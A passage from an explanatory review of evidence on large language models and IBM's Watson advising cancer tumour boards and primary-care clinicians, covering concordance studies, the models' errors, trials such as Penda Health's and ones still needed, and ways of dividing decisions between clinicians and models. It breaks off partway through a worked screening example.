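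The choice of graders may partly explain why these studies' results differ. The graders in the gynaecological study had not taken part in the board's meetings but worked at the same university hospital, so they may have shared its habits. The lung cancer graders came from elsewhere. The two studies also covered different cancers and used different prompts and versions of GPT-5, so they can't show whether the model or a typical board gives better advice.

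Asoglu and colleagues also report agreement between the model and the board, with a κ of 0.26 for one grader and 0.33 for the other. Because each grader has a separate value, κ here seems to compare the two plans' marks, not their treatments. If so, two quite different plans would count as agreeing if both received a 5. An earlier study of 102 patients, *The Role of Artificial Intelligence (ChatGPT-4o) in Supporting Tumor Board Decisions*, also found low agreement and higher marks for the board.

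ESMO Daily Reporter's *Is artificial intelligence a reliable partner for multidisciplinary tumour boards?* describes a study from Hyderabad, India, in which a tumour board and ChatGPT, using GPT-4 or GPT-5, separately considered 106 patients with cancers at 21 sites in the body. Their answers to the main clinical question fully agreed in 58 cases, partly agreed in 35 and conflicted in 13. Where they partly agreed, assessors preferred the model's advice in 21 cases and the board's in 14. If neither were better, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about three times in ten.

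The split suggests that the board and the model were each sometimes right where the other was wrong, which is encouraging for teams that combine the two. It doesn't show that the model was better.

### What the models miss

Missing information can change a model's advice. In *Utility of Artificial Intelligence for Decision Making in Thoracic Multidisciplinary Tumor Boards*, Zabaleta, Aguinagalde and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-3.5 summaries of 52 patients with known or suspected lung cancer. The model agreed with the board in 30 of the 33 cases whose summaries stated the tumour's stage, but in only 9 of the other 19. Overall agreement rose from 63% to 75% when the researchers supplied the stage.

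Those 30 and 9 agreements total 39 of the 52 cases, which is also 75%, so the split may come from the run in which the model had every patient's stage. If so, the 19 cases were probably harder for other reasons, and the rise from 63% to 75% is better evidence that stating the stage helps.

The hardest part of the decision is often judging whether surgeons can remove the tumour. Nikitaras and colleagues describe a study of 30 patients whose bowel cancer had spread to the liver. The model's recommendations matched the board's in 66.7% of cases at first, and in 93.3% once the researchers included whether removal might be possible. By then, a specialist had already made much of the difficult judgement. This may also be why ChatGPT-5.2 matched the pancreatic board in all 38 cases that its summaries labelled as borderline for surgery.

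In the Turkish study of 100 patients, ChatGPT recommended immediate surgery for eight people whom the board wanted to treat before operating. One had a pancreatic cancer that the board considered inoperable because it had grown into blood vessels. Asoglu and colleagues also cite a pancreatic study by Mergen and colleagues in which a model was right in 78.6% of cases but identified none of the patients who needed chemotherapy before surgery.

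Models can also give too little weight to frailty and other illnesses. In Zabaleta and colleagues' study, GPT-3.5 recommended surgery for an 82-year-old with poor lung function who had been diagnosed during acute respiratory failure. The board chose precisely targeted radiotherapy. Nikitaras and colleagues review a study of 179 patients with stage II colon cancer, in which ChatGPT agreed with the board less often when patients were 70 or older or were less able to carry out daily activities.

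GPT-3.5 also recommended surgery for a patient who, according to the notes, was tired of tests and did not want much more done. The board chose radiotherapy. Here the model was given the patient's wishes, but its recommendation did not reflect them. Boards can misjudge patients' wishes too, since those wishes were the most common reason for not following the Bonn boards' advice.

Another disagreement involved a patient whose scan showed two spots on the lungs. The board judged one to be harmless, but the written summary did not make this clear, so GPT-3.5 treated that spot as cancer and recommended surgery instead of follow-up. The later lung cancer study also gave its models only written reports. At many boards, radiologists show the scans and reconsider them during the meeting, so the board may know something that is not in the earlier report.

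Molecular tumour boards choose drugs based on a tumour's genetic changes, but for many rare changes the only evidence comes from small studies or laboratory experiments. In a 20-case study that Nikitaras and colleagues review, GPT-4 suggested more treatments than the human board in less time. But it relied more often on weak or laboratory evidence, and its suggestions were only moderately consistent when the researchers repeated the cases.

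Language models are also inconsistent on cases from ordinary boards. Asoglu and colleagues entered each of 242 patients' cases into ChatGPT-5 three times on the same day, and the main recommendations were the same all three times for only 90 patients (37.2%). Drug choice varied most often, followed by surgery. A study that enters each case once can't detect this. According to Asoglu and colleagues, *Discrepancies Between MDT Recommendations and AI-Generated Decisions in Gynecologic Oncology* found high overall agreement with ChatGPT-5 across 599 patients, but it entered each case only once.

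### Harmful errors and defensible differences

Some disagreements are dangerous mistakes by the model, while others are choices on which competent boards might also differ. In the lung cancer study, one model recommended the immunotherapy drug nivolumab for a patient with a bulging aorta and a blood clot, but did not discuss the risk to the blood vessels. In the Turkish study, the board recommended surgery for an oesophageal cancer that had not reached the lymph nodes, while ChatGPT suggested removing it through an endoscope, which can be reasonable if the tumour is shallow enough.

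In one large study, most of GPT-4's disagreements with a tumour board seem to have been defensible. Erdat, Yalçıner and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the accuracy of the GPT-4 model*, compared the model with a board on 610 patients and found 62 cases with poor agreement. Of the two oncologists who reviewed these cases, one judged the model's advice inappropriate in eight (1% of all patients) and the other in 16 (3%), with seven cases in common.

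This estimate is probably lower than it would be in ordinary use. When GPT-4 misunderstood a case, the researchers corrected it and resubmitted the case, and they told it when a treatment was not available in Turkey. The oncologists also reviewed only the cases where the board and the model disagreed, so they could not find mistakes that both had made.

Larger disagreements more often favour the board. Nikitaras and colleagues report that when ChatGPT-4 and a bowel cancer board substantially disagreed before treatment, the board's advice followed the German guideline in 94.1% of cases. This doesn't show how often the model's advice also followed it, but the model is unlikely to have disagreed mainly because the board had departed from the guideline.

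Raters in the colorectal study were much stricter than Erdat and colleagues' oncologists. They judged 83.7% of Gemini's recommendations safe, only slightly more than the 81.7% that fully agreed with the board. For MedGemma, 62.3% were judged safe and 57.0% fully agreed at one setting, compared with 62.7% and 62.3% at the other. The raters seem to have seldom considered a different plan safe. Both raters belonged to the board whose decisions served as the standard, so they may have treated departures from their usual practice as risks.

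Viculin and colleagues looked more closely at answers that graders had scored 1 or 2 for treatment or usefulness. GPT-5-Thinking had three such answers in its 100 cases and DeepSeek had 16. Some recommended aggressive treatment before doctors had confirmed how far the cancer had spread, and one recommended drugs suited to a slow-growing tumour for a patient whose tumour was fast-growing. The researchers did not examine the board's worst decisions in the same way, so the study can't show whether the models made more dangerous errors than the board.

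### BEACON: two boards for every case

TrialX's *Benchmarking Large Language Models Against Tumour Boards for Oncology Treatment Recommendations* describes the design of BEACON, a study that aims to measure how far boards agree with each other and with models. Researchers from the public hospitals of Paris will use 100 invented cases, 20 each for breast, lung, urological, digestive and gynaecological cancers. Two independent boards for each cancer type and five language models will receive the same written information.

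The researchers will divide every recommendation into five parts: the aim of treatment, surgery, radiotherapy, drugs and further tests. In a blinded comparison, each part will score 0, 1 or 2 points for agreement with the two boards' consensus. The two main results will be a weighted κ, which gives partial credit for near misses, and the share of recommendations that could cause serious harm. The researchers will report both because κ could be high even if a few recommendations were dangerous.

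Having two boards makes disagreement easier to interpret. If a model agrees with one board in 75% of cases, and the two boards agree with each other equally often, the model is as close to the first board as a second group of specialists is. A study with only the first board would seem to show that the model fails a quarter of the time.

BEACON will also judge boards and models against a table of guideline-supported options, which the researchers fix before they collect any data. If two boards choose different treatments and the guidelines support both, the table can show that neither is wrong. It can also show that a model was right and a board wrong, which concordance can't do. Comparing a model's agreement with the consensus to a board's would still favour the board, because each board helps create the consensus. The agreement between the two boards is a fairer benchmark.

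The invented cases leave out much of what makes real decisions difficult. BEACON excludes questions that current guidelines can't resolve and cases with incomplete or ambiguous information. Models may therefore do better in BEACON than they would with a missing cancer stage, an unclear scan or a patient who does not want more treatment. As of its August 2026 listing, BEACON was still recruiting and had no results.

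## Do tumour boards decide better when they use a model?

Tumour boards that saw a model's recommendation changed between 6% and 14% of their decisions. It is much less clear whether the new decisions were better, because in the most detailed studies only the board itself judged the changes. Few researchers have tested the combination. *Applications of large language models in tumor boards* (Konzmann, Henkel and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 31 studies, 29 of which compared a language model's recommendations with a board's.

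### Two language models in live meetings

Buhr, Müller and colleagues (2026) added two language models to the regular meetings of a head and neck cancer board at the university hospital in Mainz, Germany (*Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations*). The models, Gemma-3-12b and gpt-oss-20b, are small enough to run on an ordinary laptop, so no patient data left the hospital.

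Before each meeting, the researchers gave both models a copy of the patient's registration form, which contained the diagnosis and stage, scan and pathology reports, earlier treatment, other illnesses and the question for the board. They instructed the models to follow German guidelines first but didn't supply their text, so the models had to rely on their training.

The board discussed each of the 17 patients as usual, without knowing which cases the models had processed. As the ethics committee required, it saw the two recommendations only after it had decided. The committee also allowed the board to change a decision only if a model had raised a point that the board had overlooked or misjudged, so the board could not switch to a treatment that only looked slightly better.

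The board changed one decision (6%; 95% confidence interval 0% to 29%). A scan had shown a second abnormality that nobody had yet checked. Gemma's answer mentioned it, and the board added a follow-up examination to its recommendation. The board judged this an improvement. Its judgement is easy to accept because an unexplained finding in a cancer patient needs checking, but no outside specialist reviewed the change.

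Members also rated the models' answers individually and anonymously:

| | Gemma-3-12b | Gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings that the answer could improve the decision | 30% | 23% |
| Ratings that the answer could harm the patient | 27% | 17% |

Each model made factual errors about four patients, often over whether to give further treatment after surgery. Some answers described a biopsy as an operation to remove the tumour. Others failed to account for earlier radiotherapy recorded in the documents, and one mentioned a disease that doesn't exist, "pulmocarcinoma". For seven patients, gpt-oss gave no clear treatment recommendation and suggested more examinations.

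Larger models would probably make fewer of these mistakes. The Mainz study mainly shows that a board can fit such a tool into its meetings by spending a few extra minutes on each case.

### Watson for Oncology

A board in Bangalore, India, had followed the same sequence years earlier with 1,000 patients who had breast, lung or bowel cancer. *A prospective blinded study of 1000 cases* (Somashekhar, Sepúlveda and colleagues, 2019) reports that between 2016 and 2018 the board decided on treatment, then saw what Watson for Oncology, an IBM system, recommended and the evidence for it. The board changed 136 decisions, or 13.6%. It attributed 55% of these changes to recent evidence for a newer treatment and 30% to a better alternative for that patient.

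The researchers call the 13.6% an "incremental advantage", which assumes that every change was an improvement. No independent specialists compared the old and new decisions, and the abstract gives no patient outcomes. The board might also have changed some decisions if it had reviewed the cases again without Watson. One of the researchers had retired from IBM.

Somashekhar and colleagues also report that Watson and the board agreed in 92% of cases. That would mean only 80 of the 1,000 decisions differed from Watson's advice, which would not explain why the board changed 136. The 92% may have been measured after the board revised its decisions, in which case some of the agreement came from the board following Watson.

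While the Bangalore study was under way, a senior IBM health official wrote in slides that the company's specialists and customers had found "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations" from the product. The medical news site Stat obtained the slides, and KFF Health News summarises its report in *Supercomputer Watson Gave Erroneous And Unsafe Cancer Treatment Advice For Patients*. Fortune (2018) reports that IBM and doctors at a New York cancer centre had trained the system on hypothetical cases instead of real patients' data. No patients were harmed, according to Fortune, and IBM disputed the account, saying that 230 hospitals used its cancer and genomics products.

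IBM sold much of its Watson Health business to the investment firm Francisco Partners in January 2022. AIwire's *IBM Watson Health Finally Sold by IBM After 11 Months of Rumors* (2022) describes a unit that reportedly brought in $1 billion a year but never made a profit. The article does not name Watson for Oncology among the products sold. The assets became the company Merative, according to Medtech Insight's *IBM Divests Watson Health Assets To Focus On Cloud And AI Businesses*.

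In a more recent study by Perez and colleagues (2026), cited by Nikitaras and colleagues, boards that used a language model during their discussions had a rate of change close to Watson's. The model's input refined 10.3% of final recommendations and replaced 3.4%. Rates like these show only that boards pay attention to the advice.

### The Ukrainian comparison of board, system and both

*Prospective multi-centre evaluation of guideline−based artificial intelligence to streamline multidisciplinary tumour board* (Ivashchuk and Hovornyan, 2026) tested a system at four regional cancer hospitals in Ukraine, with separate groups for the board, the model and the two together. The system extracts recommendations from American guidelines and combines them with the patient's record. A language model then proposes a treatment and scores how well its proposal fits the guidelines. The system withholds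 any proposal that scores below 80%. A model that misreads a guideline may make the same mistake when it scores its own proposal.

In the combined group, the board and the system each made a recommendation. If they agreed, it stood, and if not, the board considered the case again. The researchers then counted how many patients had a change of diagnosis or treatment plan within six months:

| | Patients followed | Diagnosis changed | Plan changed |
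|---|---|---|---|
| Board | 203 | 18.2% | 25.1% |
| System | 197 | 19.8% | 22.8% |
| Board and system | 129 | 12.4% | 15.5% |

Ivashchuk and Hovornyan's main result is that the combination reduced changes of diagnosis or plan from 28.08% to 14.73%. The second figure can't be right, because it represents 19 patients and 20 patients in that group had a change of plan. The group also had 16 changes of diagnosis, so the true figure is between 15.5% and 27.9%, depending on how many patients had both.

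Comparing the changes of plan avoids this problem. By a standard test on the published counts, chance would produce a gap as large as the one between the combined group and the board about 4% of the time. For the combined group and the system alone, the figure is about 10%, although the paper marks that difference as significant. The evidence that the combination beats both is therefore weak, even before considering how patients entered the groups.

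Ivashchuk and Hovornyan do not describe assigning patients at random, so the groups may have differed from the start. Some patients also left the study because they later met one of its exclusion criteria, which included relapse, and those patients' plans are the most likely to change.

A change of plan is also a poor measure of a bad decision. A board may change a plan because the tumour has shrunk or the patient has reconsidered, and a board that never changed its plans would score perfectly even if they were bad. The researchers did not examine why the plans changed.

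Boards without the system took an average of 15.6 minutes to decide a case, while boards with it took 4.9. A board that makes its own decision before comparing it with the system's should need about as long as a board without the system. The shorter time suggests that boards with the system discussed cases less, perhaps because they had already seen the system's answer.

It is also unclear which model gave the advice. The paper names GPT-5.1 Thinking, but OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, a month after the collection of board reports ended. An earlier model probably produced at least some of the recommendations.

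The researchers studied whether AI could replace tumour boards and concluded that it could not. Their figures don't show whether it can. Plans changed about as often after the system's decisions as after the board's, but all the patients were 60 or younger, with no previous cancer and no other serious illness. Boards are probably most useful for the patients the study left out.

The 149 patients in a fourth group each had a single doctor, such as a surgeon or family doctor, who used the system without a board. This use could be the most valuable one where there are few cancer specialists. But for this group the researchers report only the doctors' opinions and the time they took, not how often their diagnoses or plans changed.

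### Ten patients with brain tumours

*Enhancing decision-making in glioblastoma surgery through an explainable human-AI collaboration* (Kernbach, Schroeder and colleagues, 2025) compared an expert, a model and an expert using the model, but did not involve a tumour board. The task was to predict how much of a glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, would remain after surgery: none of the visible tumour, less than 10% of it, or more than 10%. A scan within 72 hours of the operation showed which predictions were right.

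Surgeons find it hard to predict whether they can remove a tumour completely. Kernbach and colleagues cite a study in which surgeons did so in fewer than a quarter of the patients for whom they had expected to. Kernbach's team trained their model on 601 patients from five hospitals, checked it on 174 from a sixth, and then tried it on ten new patients. The expert's accuracy was 0.53, the model's was 0.73, and the expert with the model reached 0.94 (95% confidence interval 0.80 to 1.00).

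These figures are higher than the share of patients for whom each prediction was right. They are consistent with a method that treats every prediction as three yes-or-no questions, one per category, so someone who picks the wrong category still answers one of the three correctly. By that method, an accuracy of 0.53 means the expert was right about three patients out of ten, 0.73 means the model was right about six, and 0.94 means the expert with the model was right about nine.

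Even someone who always chose correctly between the expert's answer and the model's could score nine only if the two were never right about the same patient. If they were ever both right, the assisted expert must have found at least one right answer that neither had given alone. The model's explanations may have helped, since they showed which features of each patient had influenced the prediction. But Kernbach and colleagues do not say whether the assisted and unaided experts were the same person. If they were different people, the assisted expert may simply have been better at the task.

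The assisted expert was right about three more patients than the model. If the two were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap that large at least a quarter of the time. The assisted expert's six-patient lead over the unaided expert is harder to attribute to chance. Ten cases are therefore too few to establish synergy, though they can justify the larger study that Kernbach and colleagues propose.

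### Preparing and choosing cases

A model can also help a board before the meeting, by summarising records, finding gaps in them or picking out the patients who need discussion. Konzmann and colleagues think language models are well suited to summaries and documentation. They also cite studies of an older program, AI Pathway Companion, which gathered scattered records for prostate cancer cases and significantly reduced preparation time.

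A summary that everyone relies on can make a board less likely to notice an error. Suppose three specialists read the full records independently, and each has a 20% chance of missing a certain fact. All three will miss it less than 1% of the time. If they all read the same summary instead, and it leaves out the fact in 5% of cases, the whole board will miss it 5% of the time, even though the summary is more reliable than any one specialist. The Mainz models confused a tissue sample with an operation. That error would be more dangerous in a summary that the board reads before it decides than in a recommendation that it reads afterwards.

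Checking for missing information carries less risk, because the board still sees the original records. The one changed decision in Mainz came from missing information. Buhr and colleagues suggest running the check when doctors register a patient, which would leave time to arrange a missing examination before the meeting. *Artificial Intelligence and Decision-Making in Oncology* describes ADBoard, a tool designed to make sure that boards have complete information.

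A useful check must also leave out tests the patient does not need. Gpt-oss suggested PET-CT, a scan that can show where a cancer is active, for 13 of the 17 patients in Mainz, but the board wanted a new scan for only one. Following all these suggestions would have delayed treatment and exposed patients to unnecessary radiation.

Sorting cases is a form of deferral, in which the model settles routine cases or passes them quickly through the meeting. Tordjman, Bolger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models in Cancer Imaging*, describe a "Smart Virtual Assistant" for cervical cancer that determined the stage with 94–98% accuracy and flagged complex cases for fuller discussion. Accurate staging doesn't guarantee good sorting, because a patient with an early, correctly staged cancer may still need a discussion if she is frail or wants to have children.

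The model must also identify difficult cases. Konzmann and colleagues cite a brain tumour study in which ChatGPT-4's recommendations matched those of experts in clear cases but tended to include too much treatment in borderline ones. If a sorting system treated such a recommendation as final, the board would never discuss the patient. A hospital could check for such errors by sending the board a random sample of the cases classed as routine.

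### How a group might use a model's advice

A board is better placed than a single doctor to judge a model's advice because its members can check different parts of it. A radiologist can tell whether the model has misread a scan report, and a surgeon can judge whether the proposed operation is possible. The Mainz ratings fit this idea. Members' scores for the same answer were very close for some patients and far apart for others, and Buhr and colleagues think the differences may reflect the members' specialties.

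The same ratings also suggest that boards may pass over some helpful suggestions. Members thought gemma's answer could improve the decision in 30% of ratings, yet the board changed one decision in 17. The discussion may have exposed weaknesses in the other suggestions, or members who liked a suggestion may not have wanted to reopen a settled case. Buhr and colleagues acknowledge that a board may find it harder to depart from a decision it has already made, but they think deciding first reduces automation bias.

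Boards may give a model's opinion less weight than a colleague's, as the Swedish radiologists did when only the model had flagged a mammogram. They may also use it to avoid an argument, with one specialist giving way because the model agrees with another, even though it has no new evidence. *Discrepancies Between MDT Recommendations and AI-Generated Decisions in Gynecologic Oncology* calls for studies of how boards use a model's output in live meetings, including whether it increases doctors' confidence or adds to their mental burden. Researchers could learn a lot by recording each member's opinion before the output appears, after it appears and after the discussion.

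### The trial that is still needed

None of the studies above randomly assigned patients to a board with or without a model and then had independent judges assess the decisions. Nikitaras and colleagues conclude that current evidence can't establish that AI improves boards' decisions or patients' outcomes. The BEACON study described earlier will not provide that evidence, because the boards and models it compares work separately.

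A suitable trial could begin by recording the board's decision and the model's recommendation for every patient, without showing either to the other. Where they agree, the patient would receive the same treatment whoever decided. The trial would therefore randomise only the patients for whom they disagree, in one of three ways:

| Arm | What happens after a disagreement |
|---|---|
| Board | The board reconsiders the case without seeing the model's recommendation |
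| Board and model | The board sees the recommendation and reconsiders the case |
| Model | The patient is offered the recommended treatment unless a doctor finds it unsafe |

Boards in the first arm need to review their decisions a second time, because they may improve some just by returning to them. The third arm would not test a model completely alone, because it includes a safety check, but an ethics committee is unlikely to approve a design that comes closer to that.

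Specialists from other hospitals would then judge the final recommendations without knowing which arm they came from. Someone would first have to rewrite them all in the same short format. In Mainz, the board's recommendations had a median length of 20 words and gemma's had 256, so any judge could have told them apart.

Randomising only the disagreements also makes patient outcomes more practical to measure. Suppose 40% of patients die within two years, the model's advice changes one decision in ten, and each change cuts that patient's risk to 30%. Across all patients, deaths would fall only from 40% to 39%. A trial that randomised everyone would need about 37,500 patients in each of the first two arms to have an 80% chance of detecting this. If the board and the model disagree about a quarter of patients, and all the changes occur among them, deaths in that group would fall from 40% to 36%.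 A trial that randomised only those patients would need about 2,300 per arm.

Buhr and colleagues give a much lower figure, 240 patients, for detecting an improvement in a board's recommendations. But they calculated it with the test they used to compare the two models' ratings, so it seems to be the number of patients needed to tell which model is more helpful.

Complications may be a more practical outcome to measure than survival, because they appear sooner. Nikitaras and colleagues describe a Danish study in which a model predicted each bowel cancer patient's risk of dying within a year of surgery, and patients at higher risk received more intensive care around the operation. Severe complications occurred in 19.1% of these patients, compared with 28.0% under standard care. The study did not randomise patients or involve a board, and the extra care could have helped without the model.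 A trial of tumour boards could also record complications, and whether each patient received the recommended treatment and, if not, why.

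## Who should decide, and when should the model be consulted?

A hospital that wants clinicians and a model to work together must decide who gives an opinion first, when the clinician sees the model's advice, how many opinions to collect and who makes the final decision. Researchers have varied most of these choices, usually one at a time and in small experiments.

### Who looks first?

Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested whether it matters if the physician or the AI gives an opinion first. The 70 American physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, had an hour for up to six written cases, the same ones that Goh and colleagues had used. One group saw GPT-4's analysis before giving their own. The other group answered first, using ordinary reference sources, then pasted the case and their answers into the system and could revise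 their answers. In both groups, the system could set the two analyses side by side, point out disagreements and criticise each diagnosis.

The model-first group scored 85% on average and the physician-first group 82%. That difference could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6 points), and the trial was designed to detect only differences of about 10 points or more. The model-first group did better by 8.9 points (1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and the next steps, which affect the patient most directly. Neither order beat the model alone, which averaged 87% (the 90% given earlier is its median score).

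In the physician-first group, the model's diagnoses shifted towards the physician's. Everett and colleagues checked 29 cases from each group. All three of the physician's initial diagnoses appeared in the model's list in 48% of the physician-first cases but only 3% of the model-first cases. The model was instructed to disregard the physician's answers, but its input included them. The difference is more striking because the model-first physicians could read the model's list before writing their own, which should have increased the overlap.

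A model that sees the physician's answer first may repeat a mistake it would otherwise have corrected. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, only the model was right in 110. If it had adopted the physician's wrong answer in 30 of those, it could have corrected the physician in at most 80. Software can avoid this by sending the model the case without the physician's answer, storing the model's answer, and showing it only after the physician has answered. This lets the physician go first without influencing the model.

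*Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) compared AI advice given during the physician's own diagnosis with advice given afterwards. The system, PULSE, combines a medical language model with searches of the research literature. PULSE put the right diagnosis first in 57% of 82 published cases of hormonal and related diseases, many of them very rare. A senior specialist did so in 66% of the cases, junior specialists in 35%, and residents, who are doctors still in training, in 23%.

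| When physicians saw PULSE's answer | Physicians | Right diagnosis first | Correlation with PULSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| After their own diagnosis | 5 junior specialists | 48–56% | 0.72–0.88 |
| From the start | 3 junior specialists | 45–60% | 0.29–0.60 |
| From the start | 3 residents | 49–62% | 0.39–0.75 |

Accuracy was similar whether physicians saw PULSE's advice from the start or only after answering, but those who saw it afterwards ended up much closer to PULSE. If early advice anchored people, one would expect the opposite. Perhaps physicians who had already answered used their second look mainly to decide whether to switch to PULSE's diagnosis, while the others used its list as a source of ideas. At least two of the six physicians who had the advice from the start beat PULSE, and none of the five who saw it afterwards did. But the best of those six got only four more cases right than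 PULSE, and different people worked in each order, so the comparison can't establish which order is better.

With so little difference in accuracy, a hospital can reasonably choose the order on other grounds. Asking the clinician first gives the hospital a record of her unaided opinion, which it needs to check whether she and the model together do better than she does alone, and whether her skills are fading. In an emergency there may be no time for this. The Usher Institute describes stroke teams that receive a model's reading right after the patient's brain scan, then work backwards to verify it.

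### On every case, on request or only when something looks wrong?

A model can advise on every case, wait until the clinician asks, or interrupt only when it detects a possible error. Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, has tried the last two. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who train for three years and then complete a supervised internship. Penda first offered clinicians a language model's advice when they clicked a button, but they used it in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct feedback (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*).

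Penda then rebuilt the tool, AI Consult, to check the record in the background whenever a clinician finished a section such as the diagnosis. A green tick appeared if GPT-4o found no problem. A moderate concern produced a yellow bell that the clinician could open or ignore, and a serious one produced a red pop-up. The clinician had to acknowledge the pop-up before continuing, but she still made every decision.

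Penda randomly gave the new version to about half of its clinicians. Independent physicians reviewed notes from a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The error rates below follow from the published reductions:

| Type of error | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the history | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Choosing tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
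| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 50% | 13% |

The reviewers saw only the notes, so some of the improvement may be in record-keeping rather than care. Pairs of reviewers often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error, with kappas between 0.22 and 0.29. OpenAI funded the study, and the researchers included staff from OpenAI and Penda.

The timing and threshold of the alerts both mattered. Penda first considered running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. In early tests, gaps in the patient's history triggered so many red alerts that Penda had to make the tool more lenient, since clinicians who see too many alerts may start to ignore them all.

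Even well-timed alerts had little effect until Penda encouraged clinicians to respond to them. In the first month, 35–40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved, both among clinicians who saw the alerts and in a comparison group for whom the tool ran silently. Penda then introduced coaching, advocates among the staff and reports showing clinicians how they compared with colleagues. The share fell to 20% among clinicians who saw the alerts but stayed at 40% in the comparison group. The tool reduced treatment errors by 4% in the first month and by 13% afterwards.

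A tool that interrupts only when it detects a possible error can't protect against the errors it misses. The reviewers found treatment errors in 68% of visits that ended with a red result for treatment, but also in 34% of those that ended with a green one. Some of these may be errors that only a strict reviewer would count, but a clinician should not treat a green result as approval.

Fewer errors did not lead to a clear improvement in patients' health. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of other patients. The difference could be due to chance, and only about 39% of patients answered the follow-up call.

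In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues followed up with a randomised trial at Penda designed around patient outcomes. It ran from April to July 2025 and included 103 clinical officers and 9,347 patients in the main analysis. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of those whose clinicians did not. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. They estimate that the true effect is between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients.

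Experts again rated the notes, diagnoses and treatment plans more highly when clinicians had the tool. Few treatments fail in primary care, so this trial could have missed a small but real benefit to patients. Agweyu and colleagues cite an estimate that detecting modest differences in deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients. Unlike the earlier study, their trial added no incentives to use the tool.

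Neither Penda study tested the model alone, so they can show augmentation but not synergy. They also did not randomly compare alerts with advice on request. The main evidence for alerts is that clinicians made little use of the first version, which gave advice on request, but that version also differed from the second in other ways.

### How many opinions?

All these arrangements involve one clinician and one model, but a hospital could collect opinions from several clinicians and several models. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) combined 40,762 lists of possible diagnoses that physicians gave for 2,133 written cases with five language models' answers to the same cases. Groups that included both physicians and models were more accurate than single physicians, single models, and groups of only physicians or only models.

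The mixed groups did well because physicians and models tended to make different errors. An invented example shows why this helps. Each diagnosis gets one point for a first place on someone's list and half a point for a second place:

| | First place | Second place |
|---|---|---|
| Model | sarcoidosis | tuberculosis |
| Physician A | tuberculosis | pneumonia |
| Physician B | lung cancer | tuberculosis |

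Tuberculosis wins with two points, although only one of the three put it first. The wrong answers are spread over several diseases, so none of them scores as high. If the second and third opinions had come from models that also favoured sarcoidosis, the group would have repeated the first model's mistake with more apparent support.

A formula combined the separate answers, as in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment with photographs, so nobody could defer to anyone else. If physicians instead met and saw the models' answers before giving their own, combining their answers with the models' might help less. Paying several physicians to consider each case would also be hard to justify except for difficult diagnoses.

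### Splitting cases and tasks

If clinicians use advice badly, a hospital can separate their work from the model's. Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard and Eric Topol of Scripps Research argued for this separation in an editorial in the journal *Radiology*. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* summarises their three proposals. In the first, the model prepares the background from the patient's records and the radiologist then interprets the scan. In the second, the radiologist interprets the scan and the model drafts the report and suggests follow-up. The third allocates whole cases, some to the model, some to a radiologist and the rest to both.

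Under the first two proposals, the radiologist and the model do separate work. Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’* quotes the editorial's reasoning that when they work together, radiologists can either neglect the model or rely on it too much (automation bias). Separating the work doesn't remove these risks completely, since a radiologist may trust a faulty summary of the records. Rajpurkar and Topol expect hospitals to change arrangements with circumstances. For example, a trauma centre might let the model go first overnight and the doctor go first when teaching residents. They call for pilot programmes to test the proposals.

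*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) offers a method for dividing cases between a model and people that, unlike the basic deferral rule, accounts for how people respond to advice. Let x be the model's probability that the answer to a yes-or-no question is yes, and let V(x) be the share of cases people get right when they see x. If the model is calibrated, its own chance of being right is x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. The model should decide the cases where this is higher than V(x), and a person should decide the rest. For example, the model should take the cases it puts at 95% if people who see that figure are right 90% of the time, while people should keep the cases it puts at 60% if they are right on 70% of them.

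The same function shows whether to simplify the advice. Suppose people are right 80% of the time when the system shows them 20% or 80%, but 65% of the time when it shows them 50%. Replacing the 20% and 80% with a vague "50%" would lower their accuracy on those cases to 65%, so the system should show the exact figures.

Agarwal and colleagues estimated V in an online experiment in which people judged whether statements were true, then used it to predict how well five arrangements would work. They tested all five, and every prediction was within 1.6 percentage points of the result. The best arrangement let the model decide when it was confident and gave people the other cases along with its probability. Withholding the probability made almost no difference, so nearly all the benefit came from dividing the cases. When people had to make every decision, seeing the model's probability did help,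 and a simpler three-level signal worked about as well.

Clinicians may respond to advice differently from people checking facts online. The method also assumes that V stays the same whichever cases the model takes over. If receiving only difficult scans changed how well radiologists read them, the hospital would have to measure V again.

### A missed cancer against false alarms

The best way to divide decisions between clinician and model depends on how much worse one error is than another, and on how well the model sorts patients by risk. In a hypothetical group of 10,000 women, 100 have a cancer that screening could find. A radiologist finds 70% of the cancers and recalls 4% of the healthy women, regardless of the model's score. The screening service considers one missed cancer as bad as 50 needless recalls.

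If a woman's probability of cancer is p, the expected harm, measured in needless recalls, is:

- 50p if the model sends her home
- 1 − p if the model recalls her
- 15p + 0.04(1 − p) if the radiologist decides, since she misses 30% of cancers

The radiologist's decision causes the least harm when p is between about 0.11% and 6%. Below that range the model should send the woman home, and above it the model should recall her. Now compare three invented models, each of which sorts the women into three groups:

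| | Low scores | Middle scores | High scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early model | 6,000 women, 10 cancers | 3,900 women, 60 cancers | 100 women, 30 cancers |
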